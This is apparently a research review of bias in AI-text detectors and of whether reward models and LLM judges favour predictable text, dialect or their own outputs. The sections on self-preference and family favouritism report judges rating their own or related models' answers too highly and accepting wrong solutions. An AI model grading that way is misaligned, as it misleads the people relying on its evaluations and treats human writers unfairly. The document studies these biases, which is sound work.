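The RoBERTa classifier shows the pattern that Smirnov describes. It flagged news and résumés more than twice as often as Amazon reviews, and it generally gave human news articles higher AI scores than their AI counterparts. The commercial detectors instead flagged reviews most often, probably because reviews are short.

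Choosing cut-offs on the same passages used for testing makes every detector look more accurate than it is. However, the results were similar with a fixed cut-off of 0.5. Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai 0.11%, GPTZero 0.71% and RoBERTa 95%. Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on which model wrote them.

The audit has two more serious weaknesses. Its human passages come from public collections, and Pangram may have trained on some of the same texts, since it has used Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Project Gutenberg books in its own benchmark. The audit also has no student essays or academic papers, the genres that Smirnov found most at risk. Résumés are the closest substitute, but the audit has 192 of them, and a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human résumés would flag none in a sample that size about one time in twenty.

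### Later audits

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines applications to a US master's programme in public policy. Applicants in 2020, 2021 and 2022 each wrote at least five essays, almost certainly without ChatGPT, which was released one day before the 2022 deadline. The essays were private, so detection companies are unlikely to have trained on them. GPTZero labelled 0.1% to 0.3% of the essays as AI-written with high confidence, depending on the year, and Pangram labelled at most 0.1%. The researchers found no evidence of a higher rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test.

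These are probably the most relevant figures for formal writers, and they are far below the 8.0% of native speakers' formal essays that Smirnov's ELECTRA detector flagged when set to catch 90% of AI text. But they depend on which labels count as a flag. Both detectors can also label a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. If an admissions office counted that label too, Pangram's rate would rise to between 1.4% and 2.8% of essays. Because each applicant submitted several essays, between 6.3% and 11.9% of applicants would have had at least one flagged.

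Other tests of human text from before ChatGPT agree on Pangram but not on every product:

| Human text | Detector | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20,100 web pages | Pangram 4 | 2 |
| 495 passages of blogs, fiction and science | Pangram | 0 |
| 495 passages of blogs, fiction and science | GPTZero | 0 |
| 495 passages of blogs, fiction and science | Originality.ai | 19 |
| 10 Authors Guild articles | Pangram | 0 |
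| 10 Authors Guild articles | Sidekicker | 10 |

The web pages come from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). An open model from Pangram flagged 1,593 of the control pages, so even detectors from the same company can differ greatly. The research group Epoch AI ran the test on 495 passages, and The Decoder reported the test's false positives. The last two rows come from The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. Ten articles are enough to expose a very bad detector, but too few to establish that a detector is good.

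A formal writer who accepts light AI editing can be flagged even by a detector that rarely flags unedited human prose. Karr and colleagues had a language model lightly edit human abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of the edited versions. GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited versions. Whether those flags are errors depends on whether the institution allows such editing. Translation raises a similar problem. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 puts AI translations outside the detector's scope.

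The other side of Smirnov's trade-off is how much AI text these cautious detectors miss. In Epoch AI's test, no detector missed more than 0.7% of ordinary AI text, but when the AI models imitated a particular author's style, Pangram missed 10.1% and GPTZero 10.8%. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study of AI rewrites of *PNAS* abstracts, Pangram missed 6.5% of those by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the newest model tested.

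The GPT-5 result shows that a detector can catch more than 90% of AI text in a formal genre while flagging almost no human abstracts, if its training could have included text from that model. The Muse-Glimmer result is what Smirnov's argument would predict for a model missing from the detector's training data. But Pangram's misses across all 23 models had no significant relationship with release date, and nobody outside the company knows which of those models it had trained on.

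## Dialect speakers, autistic writers and other groups in AI-text detection

Formal writers risk being wrongly flagged as AI because their prose resembles the text that language models learned from. Speakers of African American English (AAE) or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, often write in ways that are harder for those models to predict, so detectors should rarely flag them. This reasoning gives no clear prediction for autistic writers. The test results don't fully match these expectations, partly because most studies compare groups that also differ in what they wrote and at what length.

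### When a gap between groups points to perplexity

Suppose a detector flags 10% of short posts and 2% of long ones, regardless of who wrote them. If three quarters of one group's posts are short, but only a quarter of another's, the detector flags 8% of the first group's posts and 4% of the second's. The first group does face a higher risk, but the difference comes from post length. Setting a minimum length would remove it, while changing how the detector handles perplexity might not.

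The conditions in which people write can have a similar effect. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, had four AI systems write Russian texts from both a neutral brief and a strict editorial one. Because the same system wrote both versions, a true measure of authorship should not have changed, but the scores from all four methods shifted, three in one direction and the fourth in the other. Removing emphasis marks changed no words, but it altered which lines the software treated as headings and turned a confident AI verdict into a human one. Kirichenko infers that part of a gap between groups may come from the circumstances in which each group usually writes.

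To attribute a gap in false-positive rates to perplexity, a researcher therefore needs comparable texts from both groups, lower perplexity in the group with more false positives, and a smaller gap among texts of equal perplexity. Regression can help test the last condition, but its results are easy to misread. If dialect raises perplexity and higher perplexity makes a text less likely to be flagged, a regression that holds perplexity constant excludes this effect, so its coefficient for dialect does not measure the gap that writers face.

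### Why dialect should look human

Yang used models from three families to compare dialect texts with standard English versions that had the same meaning. For real tweets in African American English (AAE) and their standard English rewrites, the median ratio of AAE to standard perplexity was 2.89, and the AAE version had the higher perplexity in 92% of pairs. At that ratio, a tweet with a perplexity of 30 in standard English would have a perplexity of about 87 in AAE, so a detector that flags text below 40 would flag only the standard version.

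The ratio was also above 1 when a rule-based program converted standard English into dialect: 4.92 for Singaporean English, 3.99 for Indian English, 3.13 for AAE, 2.10 for Appalachian English and 1.46 for Chicano English. These figures may be too high, since a program can put more dialect features into a sentence than a speaker would. The ratio was only 1.65 for reasoning questions in AAE, which suggests that the size of the effect depends on the kind of text.

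*Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the Gopher model, reported higher perplexity on tweets from an African American-aligned collection than on tweets from a White-aligned one. Larger models predicted both collections better, but the gap did not close.

### The BAID results on dialect

*BAID* is the largest published test of detectors on dialect. It contains 208,166 pairs of human and AI texts in 41 subgroups, covering dialect, age, race, disability and several other traits. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrote each human text to produce the AI version. *BAID* tests four open detectors at their default cut-offs: ZipPy, which uses file compression, and the trained classifiers Desklib, E5 and Radar.

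The paper reports recall, the share of a class that a detector identifies correctly, but does not state plainly which class it means. The reported precision implies that recall in the table for human texts is the share of human texts labelled as human, so subtracting it from 1 gives the false positive rate. For AAE, Desklib's recall is 0.20 in that table and 0.66 in the table for AI texts. On this reading, out of 100 texts of each kind, Desklib would have labelled 20 human texts and 34 AI texts as human. About 37% of its "human" verdicts would then be correct, close to the precision of 0.38 that the paper gives.

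| Human text | Desklib (%) | E5 (%) | ZipPy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE tweets | 80 | 29 | 2 |
| Singlish text messages | 74 | 65 | 2 |
| Standard English tweets | 65 | 3 | 1 |
| Gen Z slang | 88 | 96 | 1 |

The table omits Radar because its dialect figures fail this arithmetic check. The Desklib and E5 figures for the standard English sentences that the benchmark pairs with Gen Z slang also fail it, so there is no sound comparison for slang.

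Desklib and E5 flagged AAE and Singlish more often than standard English, the opposite of what the perplexity account predicts. ZipPy, the only one of the four detectors built to approximate perplexity, showed no useful difference because it labelled nearly every short text as human, including almost all the AI-written ones.

These results reflect the shortness of the messages more than their dialect. Desklib flagged 65% of the standard English tweets but only 15% of school essays by students who were not English learners, a far larger difference than the one between dialects. It also flagged 80% of human-written AAE tweets and 66% of AI-written ones, so in a sample with equal numbers of each, more than half of the flagged AAE tweets would be human-written.

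The comparison between dialects is also uneven because *BAID* took each sample from a different source. The AAE tweets come from one collection, the Singlish messages from a Singapore university's archive of texts, and the standard English tweets from the collection of AAE tweets and rewrites that Yang used. That last collection pairs every rewrite with its AAE original, so running the detectors on both would have kept meaning and format nearly constant.

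All three researchers work for Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, which sells its own AI detector. The benchmark includes no commercial products, so it can't establish whether Grammarly's detector treats dialect speakers better. Smirnov's near-zero rate on AAE can't establish this either, because that sample was transcribed speech.

### Race, disability and income in school essays

Essays give a fairer comparison because students in every group wrote at length for similar assignments. The next table shows the false positive rates implied by *BAID* for US school essays. A dash means that the paper's human and AI tables imply opposite gaps, probably because rows were swapped.

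| Students | Desklib (%) | E5 (%) | Radar (%) | ZipPy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13 | 71 | 34 | 79 |
| White | 14 | 79 | 35 | 83 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 18 | 81 | 36 | 85 |
| English learners | 23 | – | 37 | – |
| Not English learners | 15 | – | 35 | – |
| With a disability | 19 | – | 35 | 74 |
| Without a disability | 16 | – | 34 | 85 |

No detector flagged Black students more often than white students, and all four flagged Asian and Pacific Islander students slightly more often. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The largest racial gap is for American Indian and Alaska Native students, whose essays Desklib flagged 35% of the time, although the sample has only 184 of them. Some detectors flagged students with disabilities more often than other students, and some flagged them less often.

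*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by US students aged roughly 11 to 18. Most detectors again flagged Black students less often than other students and Asian and Pacific Islander students more often. This only partly confirms the earlier finding, because both studies draw on the same essay collection. The racial comparison also doesn't separate race from English-learner status, which could account for some of the higher rate among Asian students.

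Fewer flags for Black students would fit the perplexity account if their essays contained AAE. But race is a poor proxy for dialect, especially in school essays, where teachers expect standard English. Nobody has shown that dialect features in these essays lowered the scores. The result also seems at odds with surveys in which Black teenagers report more false accusations of AI use than their white classmates do, so teachers' suspicions may matter as much as detection software.

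When Stowe and colleagues controlled for perplexity and length in their regressions, ten of the 16 detectors were still more likely to label English learners' essays as AI-written, and two were less likely to. Perplexity, as measured by the model they used, therefore can't explain the whole gap, although English-learner status usually accounted for little of a detector's behaviour.

In the same study, seven detectors over-flagged English learners who were not white, while only one over-flagged white English learners. This contrast is weaker than it looks because the first group wrote 9,443 of the essays and the second wrote only 1,221. The margin of error for white learners is therefore nearly three times as wide, and a gap of the same size for them could easily fail to reach significance.

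*Classist Tools* (2024) found that language models assign higher perplexity to speech by lower-class characters in UK and US shows. If the same is true of essays, and detectors mistake low-perplexity writing for AI text, they should flag poorer students less often. Fast-DetectGPT and all four versions of the BiScope detector did flag them less often. Binoculars, which also relies on a language model's probabilities, flagged them more often, as did several trained detectors.

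Detector quality matters more than any of these patterns. Six of the 16 detectors did worse than guessing at separating AI essays from human ones, so their errors are a poor guide to how a usable detector behaves. Desklib was the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.994, and its average results for advantaged and disadvantaged groups differed by less than 0.01 on every trait. In *BAID*, however, Desklib flagged English learners eight percentage points more often than other students. Much of the difference may be because Stowe and colleagues tuned the cut-off on similar essays, while *BAID* used the default.

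### Gender and field of study

Li and Wan also examined sex and field of study among Asian learners of English. Their abstract describes gender effects that vary by detector, but their results table shows no significant effect of sex on any detector's accuracy. Accuracy differed by field of study for half of the detectors. One RoBERTa classifier, for example, was right about 69% of the time for science and technology students and 65% for humanities students.

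As with proficiency, these accuracy figures don't show who gets falsely flagged. AI imitations make up 92% of the texts, so if a group's false positive rate doubled from 5% to 10%, detection accuracy for that group would fall by only about 0.4 percentage points.

The same problem affects the study's most surprising result, that Binoculars was less accurate for native speakers (90%) than for learners (94% to 95%). The same 73 native speakers also form a category under both proficiency and language environment, so the analysis can't separate the effects of the two.

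### Nigerian, Kenyan and Indian English

Some of the most public complaints come from African writers who use formal standard English. NPR reports that the winner of the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing was accused of using AI and later cleared (Bartlett, 2026, *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*). One case can't establish a rate, and there appear to be no published tests of detectors on Nigerian, Kenyan or Indian English. Smirnov's Hinglish sample can't substitute for such tests, because mixing Hindi and English is very different from writing a formal essay in Indian English. Nor can Yang's high ratio for Indian English, which measures dialect grammar that a formal writer may avoid.

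Olang' (2025) offers a different explanation in *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me*. A client had asked for a "more human touch" in a proposal that Olang' had spent days writing. Olang' points out that some people had to learn English formally, and describes favoring balanced sentences and transitional phrases, which are also common in ChatGPT's writing.

The resemblance is plausible, and it would put such writers at the same risk as others who write formal prose. But it doesn't show that models took their style from Kenyans. Formal writing from many countries has the same features, and a model could have learned them from any of it. To trace the influence, researchers would need to compare Kenyan prose from before ChatGPT with formal prose from elsewhere and check which a model's output matches more closely. They would also need to test whether the match appeared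 during initial training or later, when people rated the model's answers.

### Autistic writers

Some clinicians describe autistic language as formal and repetitive, which suggests low perplexity, while others mention invented words and unusual phrasing, which suggest high perplexity. Autistic students and academics have reported false accusations of using AI, but only one study has tested the claim on a large scale.

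In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Chambers and Kelley collected 59,947 Reddit posts, each by a different user. They took "likely-autistic" posts from 13 forums about autism and a comparison group from 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice. They ran every post through the detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 text.

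| | All posts | Posts cut to 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 59,947 | 33,216 |
| Likely-autistic posts flagged | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| General posts flagged | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Odds ratio | 1.25 | 1.50 |

The odds ratios come from regressions that also include perplexity, sentence length, word length and date. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 1.1 to 1.4 for all posts and 1.2 to 1.8 for posts of equal length. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to only four or five extra flags per thousand posts. Equalising length did not remove the gap. It may have widened it, but this is uncertain because the intervals overlap and the second test dropped all posts of 300 words or fewer.

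Low perplexity doesn't explain the difference. The likely-autistic posts had slightly higher perplexity on average, which should have made them look more human. Across all posts, higher perplexity was associated with lower AI scores, but this relationship disappeared when all the posts were the same length.

The cause of the gap is harder to identify, because forum membership is only a rough sign of who is autistic. Chambers and Kelley argue that the true gap may be larger, since some people in each group belong in the other. That would follow if the groups differed only in their share of autistic writers, but they also differ in topic. An old detector might misclassify posts about diagnosis or sensory overload whoever wrote them. The researchers excluded from the general group anyone who had also posted in the autism forums. Those people's posts on other subjects would have been a useful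 test of whether the writer or the topic caused the gap.

The detector's age is another limitation, although people may still encounter it. Chambers and Kelley briefly tried a free detection website and got exactly the same scores, which suggests the site was running the 2019 model.

### What is established for each group

All of these group comparisons use open or research detectors, so none gives a false positive rate for the current versions of Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin.

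| Group | Evidence of over-flagging | Low perplexity as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| AAE and Singlish speakers | Two open detectors over-flag short messages, in an uneven comparison; essays in dialect remain untested | Unlikely, since dialect raises perplexity |
| Black students | None from most open detectors | No gap to explain |
| Asian and Pacific Islander students | Slight, from most open detectors, in overlapping sets of essays | Unknown |
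| American Indian and Alaska Native students | One large gap, in a small sample | Unknown |
| Students with disabilities | Direction varies by detector | Unknown |
| Lower-income students | Direction varies by detector | Can't explain both directions |
| Writers of Nigerian, Kenyan and Indian English | Individual accounts only | Plausible for formal prose, but untested |
| Autistic writers | Small, from one 2019 detector, with forum membership standing in for diagnosis | No, since their perplexity was slightly higher |

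## Whether models that grade text prefer what they find predictable

Predictable text may earn a writer a higher score from a grading model, even though it counts against the writer in a detector. If reward models and model judges prefer predictable text, the preference must come from how they learned to grade or predict text.

### How a model comes to grade text

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe the usual training data: pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a human annotator preferred. Training adjusts the model until the difference between the two rewards predicts the annotators' choices:

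P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

If A has a reward of 1.2 and B has 0.2, the formula gives a 73% chance that the annotator chose A. The training penalty, calculated as it is for trained detectors, is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B.

A model judge needs only a prompt, which typically contains a question, two responses labelled A and B, and a request to name the better one. Researchers often read the probabilities that the judge gives to "A" and "B", then swap the responses and average the two results. Awuni and colleagues found that their judges named a different winner after the swap in 55.4% of pairs. Random error alone can't explain that rate, because a judge that picks its favourite with probability p each time gives different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. The order of the responses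 must therefore affect the verdict, and researchers have to separate any effect of predictability from the effect of order.

A model that grades text could come to favor predictable text in two ways. The annotators may like familiar text, in which case a reward model trained on their ratings will learn the same preference. Or the grader may keep a preference for probable text from its original training, when its only task was to predict the next token.

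### Annotators who like familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue for the first route. They call the effect typicality bias, trace it to findings in cognitive psychology and report that it appears in real preference datasets. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), annotators tended to favour the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability, even when the two responses were matched on correctness.

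In its simplest form, the idea adds one term to the reward:

reward = quality + α × log p(response | prompt)

Here p is the probability the base model gives to the whole response, and α is how strongly familiar text is preferred. Suppose α is 0.1 and two equally good responses of the same length have log-probabilities of −40 and −50. The more familiar one gets an extra reward of 1, so annotators would choose it 73% of the time.

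Training a chatbot to earn such a reward can amplify the taste. Skobelev and colleagues give the standard formula for the chatbot that results:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The constant β sets how closely training holds the chatbot to the base model. The extra term in the reward raises the base probability to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose the base model splits its probability 60 to 40 between two equally good responses. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2 and the split becomes 69 to 31. If β is 0.02, the power is 6 and the split becomes 92 to 8. Collecting more preference data wouldn't help, because the reward model would only learn the annotators' taste more accurately.

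Matching responses on correctness rules out correctness as the reason annotators prefer predictable text, but they may have other good reasons. The clearer or better organised of two correct answers may also be the more predictable, and choosing it for those qualities would not show a bias. The finding is firm evidence that preference data lean towards likely text, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason.

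### Likelihood inherited from the base model

Christian and colleagues looked for signs of the second route in ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", then compared the rewards with how often each word occurs in English. The table shows how many models gave significantly higher rewards to more common words.

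| Question | Frequency alone | After controlling for positive or negative meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The control matters because positive words are more common in English and also suit the first two questions. It removes most of the effect for "best" but none of it for "worst", so something other than meaning seems to influence some models' answers. The researchers suspect leakage from the base models. But all ten models come from the Llama 3 or Gemma 2 families, and one-word answers are very different from essays. Word frequency also ignores context, which surprisal depends on.

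In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used five reward models to score full responses to 2,400 prompts, with one preferred and one rejected response per prompt. They also measured how likely each response was under ten language models. They then subtracted the median for the other nine models from each model's figure to measure how much more likely a response was under that model than under the others.

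The average correlation between this measure and the reward, ignoring sign, was about 0.1 for every reward model, or about 1% of the variation in reward rankings. For individual language models, the correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4% to 16% of the variation. A reward model may therefore favour text that suits one language model and mark down text that suits another.

If reward models inherited their taste directly, each should favour text that suits its own base model most. The detailed results don't show this:

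| Reward model | Correlation for its own base model | Correlation for Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 |

All four reward models favoured text that suited Qwen2.5-7B, though none of them is built on it, and one slightly disfavoured text that suited its own base. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may pick up the styles of the models that wrote their training examples. That would fit this pattern better than inheritance from the base model does. The analysis also doesn't control for quality, so the reward models may have favoured this text because it was better. The measure subtracts whatever the language models have in common, so it can't show whether rewards favour text that every model finds predictable, which is the question that matters most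 for human writers.

### Self-preference and perplexity

Language models used as judges often rate their own answers too highly, even when nothing in the prompt identifies the author. To explain this, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that the judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to them, as their own usually is.

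Researchers used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers from different models. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's. The researchers then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared the choices of six open models with the votes in each group. Four of the six favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than the voters did, and for those four the pattern was much the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Newer judges from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families also responded to perplexity more than the voters did.

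The test could not include GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because its perplexities were unavailable. One of GPT-4's choices suggests a different cause. When GPT-4 was asked to list blue items, its answer began with a disclaimer that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 gave only a list. The voters preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may reward answers that follow its own policies. Another judge, an OpenAssistant model, also fits the theory badly. Its own answers had lower perplexity for it, and it favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, yet it slightly undervalued its own, so favouring low perplexity is evidently not enough to produce self-preference.

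Awuni and colleagues tested whether language models favour answers from other models in their own family. They used judges and writers from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) and ruled out self-preference by never showing a judge its own answers. The judges compared answers to 194 prompts in both orders, for 9,312 verdicts in all. In all four families, the family's answers got more support from its own judge than from the other three judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have confused favouritism with good writing. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi hardly biased at all, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

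When the researchers added each answer's likelihood under the judge to their regression, the coefficient for family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Likelihood also predicted the verdicts, with a coefficient of 0.144, which means that an advantage of one standard deviation would raise an answer's expected support from 50% to about 54%. Awuni and colleagues warn against reading the 61% as the share of favouritism that predictability causes, since shared training could make a judge both better at predicting an answer and more likely to favour it. Likelihood also doesn't account for the whole family effect, since part of it remained.

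### Whether preference training adds the taste

If judge models learn annotators' taste for familiar text from preference data, they should favour predictable text more after that training than before. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The copies wrote 1,389 usable very short stories. Each copy then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, and the researchers measured how its preference for a story changed as that story became more predictable, with length held constant.

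Training clearly changed the models' writing but barely changed their judging. As measured by a model from the other family, stories by the trained OLMo-2 versions were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than those by the untrained version, and for Zephyr the drop was 24% to 25%. When the models were asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point on the best estimate, though the data don't rule out growth of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most.

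The preference was also small before preference training. OLMo-2 favoured the more predictable story by about two percentage points on an average pair, while Zephyr very slightly favoured the less predictable one. These results are evidence against preference training having a large effect on small models that judge fiction. They are weaker evidence about human annotators, because developers also use other models to label preference data. They also don't rule out a bias in essay marking, where the conventions are stricter.

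The wording of the question had a much larger effect. One trained Zephyr judge chose a story with its words in random order over the intact story 87% of the time when asked which was "more creative", but chose the intact story 88% of the time when asked which was "better". Scrambled text is extremely unpredictable, so a grader can also err in favour of high perplexity if its instructions seem to call for novelty.

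### Is predictable text simply better?

Coherent, correct prose may be both easier to predict and better. If so, a grader that rewards it is grading correctly. Nik Khah and Bahreini had this problem when trying to produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. In one attempt, they raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3, which made the stories much less predictable. They then scored four pairs for coherence without knowing which story was which. The stories generated at 1.0 all scored 5 out of 5, while those generated at 1.3 scored 2, 3, 4 and 4. In one of the latter, a river appeared on a map but, a line later, hadn't existed for centuries.

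In a second attempt, the researchers paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. Across the eight pairs from both attempts, they preferred the more predictable story in six. The sample is small and the researchers were the raters, but the result makes the objection hard to dismiss. One exception was a less predictable story that scored 4.5 and that the researchers thought better than its partner.

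A study of grading bias therefore needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the grader. Wataoka and colleagues used human votes. If predictable answers were simply better, voters should have favoured them as strongly as the judges did. Awuni and colleagues had two people label a sample of the pairs, and adding those labels left the family effect almost unchanged (0.370 before and 0.382 after). This supports the finding about family, but they didn't repeat the check for likelihood.

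Tasks with known answers allow a firmer control. In *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B solve the same mathematics problems. They kept only problems on which all three models reached the same final answer, and balanced the number of right and wrong answers. Each model then judged all 1,890 solutions. The error rates below are derived from the accuracy and balance figures in the paper.

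| Judge | Author of the solution | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 6% | 72% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 52% |
| Qwen | Mistral | 31% | 33% |
| Llama | Llama | 27% | 45% |
| Llama | Qwen | 26% | 43% |
| Llama | Mistral | 52% | 22% |

Qwen rejected Mistral's correct solutions about five times as often as its own, although the answers were identical. Mistral, the third judge, accepted about nine in ten wrong solutions, regardless of author.

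Tian and colleagues then divided the solutions into ten groups by their perplexity under each judge. As perplexity rose, all three judges shifted from accepting wrong solutions towards rejecting correct ones. A difference in correctness can't explain this, because the researchers calculated error rates separately for correct and wrong solutions. Some other property of the text could explain it, such as untidy reasoning that reaches the right answer. The judges were also poor, with accuracies between 52% and 68% where guessing would give 50%. An uncertain judge may rely more on how a solution reads, so a stronger one could show a smaller effect.

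*Fairness or Fluency?* also used known answers, but its results limit how much perplexity can explain. The researchers asked judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 11,478 multiple-choice questions, which professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. In tests where only one of the two answers was in English, most judges favoured it whether or not it was correct, although the researchers had prompted them to ignore language.

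Perplexity doesn't seem to be the only cause of the lean toward English. At the same perplexity gap, a judge was still more likely to choose an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese than when it was also in English. Adding language to the regression improved its predictions most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. But GPT-4.1 first reworded the answers to match each judge's style, and errors at that step would make perplexity look less important than it is. Differences in tokenisation between languages also make the comparison less precise.

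### Human essays and job applications

Language models wrote almost all the text in these experiments. The main exception is the set of multiple-choice answers, where the potential harm to human writers is easiest to see. A judge that favours English even when the English answer is wrong would mark students unfairly if they could answer in different languages. If all the students wrote in Swahili or Yoruba, their marks would depend more on chance, because the judges chose the correct answer less often when both answers were in one of those languages than when both were in any European language.

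For essays in a single language, the effect would depend on how predictable each group's writing is. A grader that rewarded predictability would favour the second-language writers of the 2023 TOEFL essays, whom the detectors flagged. It would mark down the second-language writers in the Czech samples, and might also mark down speakers of African American English.

Whether a lower mark is unfair also depends on what the grader is supposed to assess. A language examiner should penalise the spelling and grammar mistakes that make a text less predictable, but an employer hiring an electrician has much less reason to. An essay scorer trained on human examiners' marks can also reproduce any preference they have for familiar phrasing, and comparing its marks with theirs would not reveal the problem.

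Even a weak preference for predictable text can matter when few applicants succeed. Suppose a model scores job applications, the scores follow a bell curve, and the top 10% get an interview. The table shows the chances of an interview for two equally qualified applicants, one whose prose has average predictability and one whose prose is one standard deviation less predictable. The correlations between predictability and score are illustrative.

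| Correlation between predictability and score | Average applicant | Less predictable applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 9.9% | 8.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.0% | 4.9% |

In the second row, predictability accounts for only 1% of the variation in scores, but the less predictable applicant's chance of an interview is about a sixth lower. In the third row, that chance is nearly halved. If many employers used the same model, the same applicants would be at a disadvantage with all of them.

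To measure the effect on human writers, a researcher could give a grader two versions of an application that differ in predictability but not in content. The Wordvice manuscripts come close to this, since they include versions from before and after professional editing. Human readers would also have to rate both versions, because editing can improve a text as well as make it more predictable.

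## Reward models and African American English

To test whether graders penalise African American English (AAE), researchers pair standard English texts with AAE versions that have the same meaning, score both, and average the difference over many pairs. Most of these tests have used reward models. Any consistent gap should come from the dialect, provided that the translation changed nothing else.

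### Making the pairs

No translation method fully meets that condition. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) combined two rule-based programs that start from standard English. VALUE applies ten grammatical rules, such as leaving out "is". Three AAE speakers checked its output and, by majority vote, accepted each rule's results at least 91.4% of the time. PhonATe respells words to match AAE pronunciation. AAE-speaking linguistics students gave it 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Together, the programs turned "The result of 45 divided by 9 is 5" into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5". Few people would write that, and leaving out "is" runs the question and the answer together.

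Other researchers start from texts that AAE speakers wrote. A widely used collection pairs 2,019 AAE tweets with standard English versions that workers wrote on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The AAE is authentic, but tweets are very different from the chatbot answers that reward models usually score.

Rule-based programs introduce translation errors into the AAE version, while human rewriting introduces them into the standard version. If reward models score clumsy text lower, rule-based pairs will overstate a penalty on AAE and human rewrites will understate it. However, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) argues that tests with artificial AAE underestimate the effects of real dialect, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

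### Seventeen reward models

Mire and colleagues used 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model is correct if it gives the better one a higher score. When the researchers translated the prompts and answers into African American English, accuracy fell for all 17 models. The drop ranged from one to seven percentage points, averaged four, and was statistically significant for 12 models.

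In one case, the prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. A reward model correctly scored a refusal above the answer "1234" in standard English, but scored "1234" higher after translation into African American English.

The programs had rewritten the refusal in dialect, but they had nothing to change in "1234". The reversal may therefore come from a penalty on the only answer that contained dialect, rather than from trouble understanding the question. The same problem affects the division example, where the wrong answer was only "22.5". The lower accuracy may come from both difficulty with AAE and a penalty on whichever answer the programs changed more.

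Mire and colleagues measured that penalty directly by comparing the scores for the same text in both dialects. They also tested 2,365 human-written pairs, including the 2,019 tweets and 346 other texts. The table gives effect sizes, calculated as the average gap in scores divided by a standard deviation. Positive values mean standard English scored higher on average. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

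| Pairs | Effect sizes | Models favouring standard English | Models favouring AAE | No significant preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated answers | 0.44 to 1.03 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-written texts | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 | 9 | 2 |

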